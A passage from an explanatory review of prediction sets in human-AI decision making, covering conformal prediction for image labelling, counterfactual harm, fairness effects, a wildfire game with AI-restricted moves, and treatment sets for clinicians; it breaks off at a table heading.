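
Image labelling has correct answers, unlike a choice between two jobs, so researchers can count how often a set contains the right label and how often people then pick it. Most of the studies described here use conformal prediction to build the sets.

### How conformal prediction builds a set

For each picture, a classifier gives every possible label a confidence between 0 and 1, and these add up to 1. The confidences are often unreliable, so a label with a confidence of 0.9 may be right much less than 90 per cent of the time. Conformal prediction works around this in four steps:

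1. The developer collects n examples with known right labels that the classifier did not see in training. These are the calibration examples.
2. For each example, the developer calculates a score, which is 1 minus the confidence that the classifier gave to the right label. A score near 1 means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1) × c, rounded up, where c is the desired coverage. This score is the threshold.
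4. For a new picture, a program calculates the score of every possible label and returns all labels that score no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and a desired coverage of 90 per cent, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the program returns every label with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the classifier gives wolf 0.55, husky 0.35 and fox 0.10, the set is wolf and husky. If a clearer picture gives wolf 0.97, the set is wolf alone. A longer set means that the classifier is less sure.

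The new picture's right label also has a score, though nobody knows yet which label is right. If the picture comes from the same source as the 99 examples, that score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. In 90 of those positions, it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the right label.

This argument holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier produces high scores, which raise the threshold and give the user longer sets. If the developer asks for 99.5 per cent coverage from 99 examples, the threshold would be the 100th score. There are only 99 scores, so the program has to return every label.

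### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90 per cent is an average. Suppose nine in ten animal photographs are taken in daylight and the rest at night, and the sets cover 98 per cent of the daylight photographs but only 18 per cent of the night ones. Average coverage is 90 per cent, but someone looking at a night photograph should not trust the set at all. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, note that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data, yet some applied papers call these sets "personalized".

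The guarantee also holds on average over random draws of the calibration examples. With 99 examples, a developer who aims for 90 per cent coverage typically gets a true coverage about 3 percentage points above or below that. With 9,999 examples, the typical difference is 0.3 points.

New pictures also have to resemble the ones used for calibration. If the developer calibrated the system on winter photographs and people use it in summer, coverage can fall without warning. Some methods give more weight to calibration pictures that resemble the new ones, but the developer then needs to know how the data has changed. Others adjust the threshold after recent errors, which requires knowing the right answers.

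Calibration examples also need known correct labels, which treatment decisions in medicine rarely provide. Conformal prediction treats the annotators' labels as correct, so it can correct for a classifier's misplaced confidence but not for labelling errors. If the annotators labelled every husky as a wolf, the sets would include "wolf" for huskies at about the target rate.

### A trial with three tasks

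Coverage is of little use if people can't find the right label in the set. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested this with a randomised trial of 450 people recruited online. They published their plan beforehand, but later switched to a simpler statistical test and replaced a set of tweets because many turned out not to be in English.

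Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as a company or a politician. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the classifier's top three labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. Participants did not have to choose from the set, and they knew how often the sets contained the right answer. After 20 practice examples, each person labelled 100 photographs or 50 texts.

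The table gives the effect of conformal sets in standard deviations of the participants' results, the usual way of comparing effects across tasks.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Possible labels | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Average set size | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Accuracy against no help | +0.8 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Accuracy against three labels | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
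| Speed against no help | 0.4 faster | 0.2 slower | 0.9 faster |

All six gains in accuracy were statistically significant. In the emotions task, people got 59.1 per cent right with conformal sets and 55.4 per cent with three labels, a gain of 3.7 percentage points, or 0.4 standard deviations. The effect on speed was clear only for names, where conformal sets also beat three labels by 0.9. Reading a list can take as much time as people save by considering fewer labels.

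The gain over three labels could be because conformal sets are shorter or because their length indicates the classifier's uncertainty, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations. Higher coverage can't explain it, because the top three labels contained the right answer at least as often as the conformal sets did. In a follow-up with 50 new people, Cresswell and colleagues raised the average set size for emotions from 2.49 to 2.77, and accuracy fell from 59.1 to 56.9 per cent. That drop is small enough to be chance, but the follow-up had fewer single-label sets, which were the ones that helped most in the main trial.

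The participants treated the advisory sets as almost binding. In the objects task, they chose from the conformal set 95 per cent of the time, close to the stated coverage of 94 per cent. These figures don't show whether the participants chose outside the set when it lacked the correct label.

Nobody in the trial saw only the classifier's top label, so the trial can't show whether a set is better than a single answer. An earlier experiment by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller made that comparison, but Cresswell and colleagues object that its designers picked images to highlight cases where the top label was wrong. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) reports another preregistered experiment, which is more informative. On easy images, people did no better with conformal sets than with the top label or a fixed number of labels, and sometimes did worse.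 The sets had some advantage, especially when they were small, on images unlike those the classifier was trained on, where the coverage guarantee is least secure.

In two of Cresswell and colleagues' three tasks, the classifier alone was also more accurate than the people it helped. In the emotion task, its top label was right 67.2 per cent of the time, against 59.1 per cent for people given conformal sets. If matching the annotators' labels were all that mattered, the best policy for that task would be to use the classifier alone. People are usually kept involved because they may know something the labels leave out, and scoring answers against those labels can't measure that.

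All the participants were members of the public doing tasks that needed only fluent English. There is less evidence from professionals. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* mentions a study in which doctors and nurses used a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions, and improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

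### When people must choose from the set

In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed requiring experts to choose a label from the set, so that they don't have to judge when to ignore it. They accept that an expert should still be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances, as pilots can with systems that normally restrict their choices.

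A binding set limits the expert's accuracy to the coverage of the set, but every wrong label it removes is one fewer mistake to make. To predict the result, Straitouri and colleagues start from the mistakes that experts make without help. Suppose that experts who see a wolf answer "wolf" 60 per cent of the time, "husky" 25 per cent, "fox" 10 per cent and something else 5 per cent. The model assumes that removing labels leaves the proportions among the others unchanged. With a set of wolf and husky, the chance of a right answer is

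60 / (60 + 25) = 71 per cent.

With wolf and fox, it is 60 / 70, or 86 per cent. Both sets have two labels, including the right one, but the second leaves out the label that experts most often confuse with it.

Longer sets have higher coverage but are harder to choose from, as these invented numbers illustrate:

| Coverage | Right answers when the set contains the label | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
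| 99% | 80% | 79% |
| 95% | 92% | 87% |
| 85% | 99% | 84% |

The highest coverage gives the worst result here, so Straitouri and colleagues don't fix the coverage in advance. With 99 calibration examples there are only 99 possible thresholds, so a program can estimate the experts' accuracy at each one and pick the best. In simulations based on real experts' answers, experts using the system made about 80 per cent fewer errors than experts working alone, and over 72 per cent fewer than the classifier alone. The combination can beat both because a classifier often rules out the label that a person would have wrongly chosen.

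Those simulations used a model of how people choose, and real people may choose differently. In the later experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the set than when they could also choose other labels. Their accuracy differed somewhat from the model's predictions, but it rose and fell with set size in the same way.

Standard conformal sets are probably not the best sets to give people, because developers calibrate them without considering which labels people confuse. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) reviews earlier work in which one group built sets with a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step, and found that people were more accurate with them than with standard conformal sets.

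### People who would have been right alone

A binding set can raise average accuracy and still turn some right answers into wrong ones. Suppose someone labelling 100 photographs would get 77 right alone. The binding sets leave out the right label for ten photographs, including six that the person would have got right, so the system causes six new errors. Among the other 90 photographs, the shorter lists turn 15 wrong answers into right ones, and the total rises from 77 to 86.

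*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* calls this counterfactual harm because identifying it means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The paper's method can estimate the harm before anyone uses the system. A developer collects people's unaided answers and calculates the share that are right but missing from the set, which is 6 per cent in the example.

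That count is exact only if removing wrong labels never makes a person miss a right answer they would otherwise have chosen. Nobody can check this, because a person can't label the same picture for the first time twice. The paper also offers a weaker assumption, that people on average do at least as well with a shorter set, as long as it contains the right label. Experiments can check this assumption, but it gives only a range for the harm. The upper limit also counts every photograph that the person would get wrong alone even though the set contains the right label. The example has 19 of those, so the harm is between 6 and 25 per cent.

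Under the stronger assumption, a developer can choose a threshold that keeps average harm below a chosen limit. With 99 unaided answers, the method counts the right answers that the sets exclude, adds one for safety, and divides by 100. The sets can therefore exclude at most four right answers if the limit is 5 per cent, and none if it is 1 per cent.

The paper applied this to unaided answers from a study in which 145 people chose one of 16 labels for each distorted photograph. It left out the most heavily distorted photographs, on which people did poorly. For each of five classifiers, every threshold caused some harm unless the set always contained all 16 labels, which made it no help. The thresholds that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1 per cent. Answers from 2,751 people who had used binding sets showed the same conflict between accuracy and harm. These results all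 come from one collection of images, and the calculation treats every error as equally bad, however similar the wrong label is to the right one.

Whether 15 improved cases justify six harmed ones depends on who is harmed. A company sorting holiday photographs would accept the harm. A hospital might not, because a patient whose doctor would have been right without the system still has a grievance, even if results improved on average.

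### Who benefits

Advisory sets can also make people less accurate, and the losses may fall mostly on one group. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran a second preregistered trial, with 600 participants, to test whether sets help participants equally with pictures, texts and recordings of people from different groups.

A common proposal for fairness is to calibrate each group separately, so that the sets contain the right label equally often for every group. Cresswell and colleagues suspected that this would backfire. If a classifier is worse at recognising the occupations of older people, the only way to include the right label more often for them is to make their sets longer. Longer sets are harder to use, so the group that the classifier already serves badly would get less useful help.

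For each task, 50 people had no help and 50 saw each of three types of set, all with a target coverage of 90 per cent. The table compares the groups that benefited most and least. A value of 1 means the sets improved the odds of a right answer equally for both groups.

| Task | Groups | Ordinary conformal sets | Sets with equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | Age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
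| Occupation from a biography | Gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a recording | Gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equal coverage widened the gap in all three tasks. In the photograph task, it reduced the largest difference in coverage between age groups from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but raised the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. With equal-coverage sets, the odds of a right answer were 1.37 times the unaided odds for photographs of younger people and 0.91 times for photographs of older people. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time without help would then be right 76 per cent of the time on photographs of younger people and 68 per cent of the time on photographs of older people.

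The fall for older people was not statistically significant by itself, and the ratios in the table are descriptive. The evidence is that the results go in the same direction in all three tasks.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set sizes instead of coverage, but in their own results, nearly equal sizes did not always give a lower ratio. The third type of set, designed for a chosen average size, differed in size by only 0.01 labels between men's and women's biographies, yet its ratio was about 1.34, as large as the one for equal coverage. Equal set sizes may often help, but a developer would have to measure people's accuracy to know.

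### Whether coverage is the right measure

The value of high coverage depends on how well the person choosing can recognise the right label. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes: an expert who always recognises the right label when it is in the set, and a guesser who picks from the set at random. With a set of four labels and 95 per cent coverage, the expert is right 95 per cent of the time and the guesser about 24 per cent. With two labels and 85 per cent coverage, the expert falls to 85 per cent and the guesser rises to about 43 per cent. Real people are somewhere in between, but a developer who reports only coverage is giving the expert's accuracy.

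Hullman and colleagues object more broadly that there is no single best way to use a set, because it doesn't show which of its labels is more likely. With a reliable probability for each label, a rational person could decide what to do by weighing each possible mistake by its likelihood and severity. In the image-labelling experiment that compared conformal sets with single labels, some participants said they decided on a label first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others said they looked at the set first and considered only those labels.

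Checking a guess against the set can mislead, because the coverage rate is an average over all pictures. Someone who thinks an animal is a fox and sees a set of wolf and husky with 95 per cent coverage may conclude that there is a 5 per cent chance it is a fox, even though the picture may be of a kind that the classifier usually gets wrong.

The guarantee also doesn't account for anything that only the person knows. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor assessing skin conditions from photographs sent by patients. If a patient mentions that a mole has been growing, the coverage for all patients is a poor guide to the coverage for patients with growing moles. Reliable probabilities have the same weakness when they are based on the photograph alone, and with many possible labels they require far more data than developers usually have. Hullman and colleagues therefore want developers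 to start from what the decision requires rather than always show probabilities. For example, developers could set a minimum standard for the results and then seek the highest coverage that meets it.

Cautious people who know only the set and its coverage do have a clear rule for choosing, according to a 2025 result by Kiyani and others that Hullman and colleagues discuss. To keep their losses as low as they can in, say, 90 per cent of cases, they should treat every label in the set as possible and take the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

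Suppose the doctor's set contains psoriasis and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and the losses are as follows:

| Action | If psoriasis | If melanoma | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat at home | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Refer to a specialist | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The cautious rule is to refer the patient. A doctor who wanted the lowest average loss would refer the patient only if the chance of melanoma were above 11 per cent, and the set doesn't include that chance. Kiyani's result therefore supports sets for people who want protection against bad outcomes, but doesn't show that a set is better than a reliable probability when both are available.

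The rule also doesn't protect against diseases left out of the set. If melanoma narrowly misses the threshold and the set contains only psoriasis, the rule is to treat at home, even though melanoma is still possible. A missed melanoma lowers coverage no more than a missed harmless rash. Raising the coverage would keep melanoma in more sets, but a doctor who follows the rule would then refer more patients who have nothing worse than psoriasis.

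## A wildfire game in which the AI limits the player's moves

In many tasks, unlike labelling photographs, each decision affects the ones that follow. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested binding sets in one such task, a computer game about fighting a forest fire.

The map is a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. On each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, which then counts as burnt. Otherwise, a burning tile goes out after three turns, but it may set fire to its neighbours before then. Each healthy tile has one to nine trees, and each tree adds 10 percentage points to the chance that a burning neighbour sets the tile alight in a given turn. A tile with three trees and two burning neighbours therefore has a 1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent chance of catching fire in a given turn. The game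 ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

### The margin rule

An AI agent, which learned by trial and error in 150,000 simulated games, gives every burning tile a score. The score estimates how well the game will go if the agent puts out that tile now and plays as well as possible afterwards. A program then rescales the scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The player can select only tiles whose scaled score is within a set margin of the best, and the other burning tiles look faded.

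Suppose the four highest scores are 1.00, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.40. With a margin of 0.10, a tile must score at least 0.90, which leaves the player two moves. Widening the margin to 0.15 lowers the threshold to 0.85 and leaves three.

At a margin of 1, every tile qualifies because no scaled score is below 0, so the player can move as freely as they could without the AI. At a margin of 0, only the tile the agent scores highest qualifies, so the player just carries out the agent's decisions.

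This system removes moves only because the agent gives them low scores, whereas a shield removes moves that could break a safety rule. The agent's scores are scaled relative to the other tiles on the map. Suppose three tiles have unscaled scores of −20, −22 and −24. Rescaling turns these into 1, 0.5 and 0, and a margin of 0.10 leaves only the first. Adding a fourth tile with a score of −60 changes the scaled scores to 1, 0.95, 0.90 and 0, so the same margin leaves three tiles, even though the first three are no better than before.

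### How the algorithm finds the best margin

The best margin depends on how well people play, so a designer has to test different margins with real players. Testing every margin would take too many games. Straitouri and colleagues reduce the number of games needed by making sure that similar margins give similar average results, so a few games at one margin also provide information about nearby margins.

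The program adds a small random boost to the score of every tile except the best, so that a tile's availability changes gradually with the margin. Without the boost, the tile scoring 0.88 would be unavailable at a margin of 0.119 and always available at 0.12. With the boost, it is available about 5 per cent of the time at a margin of 0.10, about 32 per cent of the time at 0.11, and always from 0.12 upwards. Average results therefore also change gradually.

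The search is a bandit algorithm in which each margin is one option:

1. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into two halves and tries the middle of each, 0.25 and 0.75, in four games.
2. It drops any range whose average reward is too far below the best one found. With the study's settings, the allowed gap in the first round is 38.5 points.
3. It cuts the remaining ranges in half and repeats the process, with four times as many games per range and half the allowed gap.

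By the fifth round, each range is about 0.03 wide and gets 1,024 games, and the algorithm drops any range that is more than about 2.4 points behind.

Dropping a range after testing its middle is safe only if the reward can't rise steeply nearby. Straitouri and colleagues prove a limit on this steepness, but it is far too loose to help here. With their settings, it allows a change of 0.01 in the margin to alter the average reward by at least 16,000 points, in a game with only 100 tiles. For the search, they assumed a change of at most 1.5 points, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the proof.

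They tested the algorithm on results they had already collected from players. It came closer to the best margin in those results than a method that spread the same number of games evenly over 100 margins.

### What the players achieved

For the main study, Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people online to play ten games each, 16,000 in total. Players completed a tutorial and had to pass a short test on the rules. The top tenth earned double pay, as an incentive to try hard. Each margin was used in 400 games. Most of the margins were between 0 and 0.3, because simulations based on 30 volunteers had suggested that the best one would be in that range.

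The best results came at margins of around 0.08 to 0.12, where players could choose only among tiles that the agent rated almost as highly as its top-rated tile. At the best margin, the average reward was 29.65 per cent higher than for people playing alone and 2.31 per cent higher than for the agent playing alone.

The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so a higher reward means a smaller loss. If people playing alone lost 50 tiles per game, these percentages would give the following results:

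| Who plays | Tiles lost |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 50.0 |
| Agent alone | 36.0 |
| Person choosing from the agent's set | 35.2 |

Replacing the person with the agent saves 14 tiles, and letting a person choose from the agent's set saves less than one more tile. A gain of 2.31 per cent would be only about two tiles even if the agent lost the whole forest.

Such a small gain could partly be luck, because Straitouri and colleagues picked the best margin using the same games that measured its advantage. If results varied between games with a standard deviation of 20 tiles, an average over 400 games would typically be off by one tile. Even if five margins were all just as good as the agent alone, the highest of their averages would be about 1.2 tiles too high, which is more than the gain in the table.

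Straitouri and colleagues also pooled the games with margins from 0.08 to 0.12 and found a statistically significant difference from the agent alone (p = 0.01). Pooling reduces the effect of luck, but the test doesn't correct for choosing that range after seeing the results. The simplest check would be to run new games at the chosen margin, but they describe none. The gain over people playing alone is far too large to be explained by luck or the choice of range.

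Straitouri and colleagues say that their method ensures that people do at least as well, on average, as either they or the agent would alone. The search for the best margin includes both ends of the scale, 0 and 1, and one of these is best if sets don't help. But the guarantee holds only if the search finds the best margin, and it covers only average reward. A player can still lose a game because the set excluded the right move. Binding sets cause the same kind of counterfactual harm in image labelling.

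### How a weaker player can improve a stronger agent

The agent in the wildfire game could see the whole map, so the players had no information that it lacked. They could still improve on its choices if their mistakes differed from the agent's.

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) studied this mathematically in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, where an algorithm shows a person some of the available options and lets them pick. They prove that a more accurate party can sometimes gain from working with a less accurate one, but that the combination always does worse if the algorithm's ordering influences how the person ranks the options. The wildfire game marked which tiles were available without ranking them, which may have helped players judge for themselves.

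*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows that an algorithm can help a person without sharing their preferences. In the paper's example, Alice wants the best of three routes but mistakes the second-best for the best 10 per cent of the time. If a route planner offers her only the best and the worst, she always picks the best. A planner that fully shared her preferences would offer the best two, and she would still make her usual mistake.

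The misaligned planner helps because it still includes Alice's favourite and removes the route she confuses with it. If it offered only the second-best and worst routes, she could never take the best one. Song and colleagues' result therefore gives no reason to expect that limiting the options will protect people when the proxy gives the best option a low score.

### When the agent has the wrong goal

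Straitouri and colleagues trained the agent to save as many tiles as possible, which was also the players' goal. The study therefore shows that people can slightly improve a competent agent's performance, but it doesn't test whether they can correct an agent whose objective is misspecified.

To test that, the players would need a goal that the agent lacks. For example, players could have to protect a village on some of the tiles, while the agent values every tile equally. If the agent gave the burning tile next to the village a scaled score of 0.70, a margin of 0.10 would prevent players from putting it out, even though they could see the danger.

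A narrow margin lets people correct only small errors. By the earlier calculation for proxy errors, a margin of 0.10 is certain to include the best tile only if every scaled score is within 0.05 of the truth. In the disk example, on the same scale, deleting the backups scores 1.00, the runner-up 0.90 and clearing the caches 0.75. With a margin of 0.08, the owner could only delete the backups, while a margin of 0.30 would let them clear the caches instead.

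The search for the best margin could make this problem worse. Suppose a designer looks for the margin with the highest proxy score, testing each one with owners who know that the backups matter. At a margin of 0.30, these owners clear the caches and earn 75 points, but at a margin of 0 they have to delete the backups, which earns 100. The search would choose 0 and take away the owners' choice, because avoiding the harmful plan lowers the proxy score. If the designer measured true value instead, the search would avoid a margin of 0. In the wildfire game, the score was the players' goal by definition, so it couldn't differ from true value.

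Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy and say that high-stakes use would require extending the method to account for safety and fairness. A designer could apply a safety rule before the margin and let people reject the whole set. But tuning the margin on real cases would expose people to bad margins while the designer searched for a good one, which would be hard to justify in a hospital.

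### Related experiments

No one seems to have replicated the wildfire study so far. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) reports a later, related experiment with chess players, but it tests single recommended moves. It compares moves from the chess program Stockfish with those from a method called Valuemax, and players have to continue the game after the recommended move. Who makes the later moves also matters in the wildfire game, because the agent scores tiles as if it will make all of those moves itself. The best tile for the agent may not be best for a person who plays on differently.

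An older study comes closer to testing people who have information the AI lacks. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an AI copilot for a game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot wasn't shown the flags and had to infer the landing site from the player's control inputs. It used the same margin rule, without the random boost, and carried out the permitted action closest to what the player had pressed rather than asking the player to choose one.

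All 12 players landed at the right site more often and crashed less often with the copilot than without it. The players' knowledge of the site helped the teams land correctly more often than the copilot alone, but their control also led to more crashes. In simulations, the copilot alone rarely crashed but reached the site in only 2.6 per cent of attempts. A simulated pilot with slow reactions succeeded 15 per cent of the time alone and 28.7 per cent with the copilot.

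Reddy and colleagues found the same pattern with four people who had to land a real drone and point its camera at an object that only they knew about. They call this evidence mainly anecdotal because so few people took part. In both tasks, the copilot lacked information about the goal, but its training rewarded it for achieving what the person wanted. These experiments therefore don't test an AI system that pursues the wrong goal either.

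The simulations also showed that one margin may not suit everyone. The best margin was about 0.5 for a pilot with slow reactions and for one who sometimes pressed the wrong key. It was 0 for a pilot who steered towards the site but never used the main engine, because the copilot needed only a direction from the pilot. Straitouri and colleagues used a single margin for every player and every situation within a game, and suggest varying it between situations might improve the results.

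## Sets of treatments for clinicians

Players in the wildfire game saw the same map as the agent, but doctors usually know things about their patients that aren't in any computer record. A patient may dread one side effect, live too far away for weekly infusions, or have reacted badly to a drug years ago. Many treatments also have such similar effects that the data can't show which is better.

Survival is often the proxy objective in this field because it is easy to measure. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) suspect that this makes many treatments look interchangeable when they aren't. For example, two doses of a drug may keep the same number of patients alive, while the larger one causes severe side effects. If a system offers both doses, the doctor and patient can weigh the side effects without anyone having to add them to the objective.

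### Treatments that are nearly as good

The idea goes back to *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014), first published in a journal in 2011. Milani Fard and Pineau expected doctors to reject a system that prescribes a single treatment, so they proposed policies that list several for each situation. Whichever treatments the doctor picks, the expected result must stay within a chosen fraction of the best possible.

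They applied this to data from a trial of more than 4,000 people with depression, who could go through up to four rounds of treatment. The score was the chance of remission. For patients with the mildest symptoms, the method listed these treatments in the second round:

| Loss allowed | Treatments listed |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1% | Cognitive therapy |
| 1.5% | Cognitive therapy, sertraline |
| 2% | Cognitive therapy, sertraline, bupropion, citalopram with buspirone |

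The losses are fractions of the best achievable chance, so a 2 per cent loss from a 40 per cent chance would leave 39.2 per cent. A trial of this size can't measure such small differences once researchers split the patients by treatment, round and severity, so random variation probably determined some of the entries. Milani Fard and Pineau recognised that limited data is a second reason to return a set, but left methods for handling it to future work.

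They also wanted to test the sets on people, but a study with doctors would have been too costly. Instead, they recruited people online to click through Wikipedia looking for pages that contained a target word. Some players saw words from the computer's set highlighted as hints, which they could ignore. For three of the four target words, players with hints found more pages than either players without them or the computer alone. For "marriage", players with hints found an average of 2.63 pages, players without them 1.94, and the computer 1.88. The hints made no clear difference for "animal", where the computer did much worse than the players. No group saw only the computer's top choice, so the experiment can't show whether several hints are better than one.

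### How small losses add up

A patient's treatment involves many decisions, and a small loss can recur at each one. If each of ten decisions gives up 5 per cent of the value still attainable, the patient is left with 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of the original value. An 80 per cent chance of survival would fall to 48 per cent.

Tang and colleagues prevent this by assuming the worst about later choices. Let V*(s) be the best expected result for a patient in state s, and let ζ be the fraction that the whole course of treatment may lose. Q(s, a) is the expected result of giving treatment a now and then always choosing the worst treatment that the later sets allow. The set for state s contains every treatment for which

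Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s).

For example, suppose ζ is 5 per cent and a patient needs two treatments in a row. The table shows the chance of survival for each combination.

| First treatment | With the better second treatment | With the worse second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% |
| B | 77% | 74% |

The best chance is 80 per cent, and the first treatment must leave a chance of at least 76 per cent. After B, the best remaining chance is 77 per cent, but the second set includes any treatment with a chance above 73.2 per cent. A doctor who picks from the set both times could therefore end up at 74 per cent, below the limit. Tang's rule uses this 74 per cent to assess B, so it excludes B. It keeps A, which leads to at least 78 per cent.

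The rule works backwards from the last decision, which can use the full 5 per cent. An earlier treatment qualifies only if its loss, combined with the losses the later sets allow, stays within that limit. Milani Fard and Pineau give an example in which two different collections of sets each stay within the limit but their combination does not, so a designer has to decide at which points doctors get more choice. If ten decisions shared a 5 per cent loss equally, each could account for only about 0.5 per cent.

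Tang and colleagues measure losses as fractions because a fixed margin would allow proportionally larger losses for the sickest patients. Losing 4 percentage points matters less to someone with a 90 per cent chance of survival than to someone with an 8 per cent chance.

The rule can fail if a patient can return to an earlier state. Tang and colleagues' example, put in medical terms, is a delay that reduces the value by 19 per cent when the limit is 20 per cent. A single delay is within the limit, so the set should include it. But if the set always includes it, a doctor could postpone treatment for ever, so the set should also exclude it. A designer can solve this by counting how often the patient returns to the state, as with the robot that could always wait once more.

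### Results from sepsis records

Tang and colleagues tested their method on the intensive-care records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Every four hours, the system chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It received 100 points if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died in hospital. With ζ at 5 per cent, half of the 750 patient states had more than one treatment in their set.

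Many of the sets made medical sense. They often grouped similar amounts of fluid, and they included more options for healthier patients than for sicker ones. But some sets paired very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors with no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that both options led to similar results. Another possibility is that there was too little data. The system could consider any treatment that doctors had given at least five times in a state, and five cases are little evidence of what a treatment does.

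Tang and colleagues used two methods to estimate how patients would have fared under the policy. Both give more weight to records in which doctors did what the policy recommends.

| Who decides | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as recorded | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| System with one treatment | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| System with sets | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The sets lost about 8 per cent of the single policy's value by one estimate and 3 per cent by the other. Both estimates for the single policy look too high. If we ignore the small discount on later results, a value of 92 means that about 4 per cent of patients would die, compared with the 13 per cent who died under their actual doctors. Better doses of fluid and vasopressors are unlikely to prevent two-thirds of deaths. Tang and colleagues warn that such estimates have serious limitations, and say they mainly aimed to find reasonable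 alternatives rather than the best policy. Their proof of the 5 per cent limit doesn't cover this data, because patients in it can return to an earlier state.

### When the data can't separate the treatments

Tang's rule treats each estimate as exact. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) uses the uncertainty in the estimates to build sets of treatments, for a single decision rather than a series. It starts from the practical problem that when two treatments work equally well, different learning methods often recommend different ones for the same patient, even if they learned from the same data.

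Their main method is the greatest-lower-bound rule. For each treatment, a statistical model estimates a range for the average result in patients like this one. The rule finds the treatment with the highest lower end and keeps every treatment whose upper end is at least as high as that. Suppose the ranges for three treatments are as follows, in percentage chances of recovery:

| Treatment | Range | Upper end at least 60? |
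|---|---|---|
| A | 60–70 | Yes |
| B | 58–68 | Yes |
| C | 40–55 | No |

The highest lower end is 60, so the rule keeps A and B. It drops C because the top of C's range is below the bottom of A's. If more data narrowed A's range to 64–66 and B's to 61–63, only A would remain.

If the ranges are valid at the 90 per cent level, the set has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing one of the best treatments. This guarantee holds for each type of patient the model can distinguish, whereas that of conformal prediction holds only on average over all patients. But it requires valid ranges, and Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues acknowledge that few methods produce them.

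The rule also keeps treatments that nobody knows much about. A new drug with a range of 20–90 would join A and B in the set, because it might be better than both. A doctor who sees only the three names could assume the new drug has been proven as good as A and B, so the system should show the ranges too.

A second method adapts conformal prediction by using a learning algorithm's guesses at the best treatment in place of known correct answers. The method can replace some of these guesses with random treatments, which makes the sets larger and helps protect coverage when the guesses are wrong. The number of guesses to replace depends on quantities that can't be observed.

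### What a set is worth

The value of a single recommendation is the average result if every patient receives it. The value of a set also depends on what the doctor picks. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues describe this with a choice function, which gives the probability of each pick from a set. The set-policy value is the average result under that choice function. For one type of patient, it is

value = Σ δ(a) × μ(a),

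where the sum runs over the treatments in the set, δ(a) is the probability that the doctor picks treatment a, and μ(a) is its average result.

Records don't show how doctors would choose from sets they have never seen, so Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues model the choice in two ways. The uniform model assumes that doctors pick each treatment in the set with equal probability, which gives a lower limit on the true value as long as real doctors choose at least as well as chance. The historical-practice model assumes that doctors keep their past habits, so if they used A half as often as B, they will also pick A half as often as B from a set of the two.

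Suppose treatments A, B and C have true cure rates of 65, 63 and 48 per cent, and doctors have given them to 30, 60 and 10 per cent of patients.

| Set | Uniform value | Historical-practice value |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 64.0 | 63.7 |
| A, B and C | 58.7 | 62.1 |

Adding C lowers the result by over 5 points if doctors pick at random, but by less than 2 if they keep avoiding it. Straitouri and colleagues also assumed, for image labelling, that a shorter list leaves people's habits unchanged. Both versions treat the set as binding, because they assume doctors never choose a treatment outside it.

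### Tests on invented and real patients

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues first tested their methods on simulated patients, for whom they knew the best treatments. Of the four treatments, the first two were equally good and better than the others for about 64 per cent of patients, and the third was best for the rest. In a second test, the best treatments followed a more complicated pattern. The last column of the table gives the average result, on the simulation's scale, when a treatment is picked at random from the set.

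| Test and method | Contains a best treatment | Contains all the best | Average size | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
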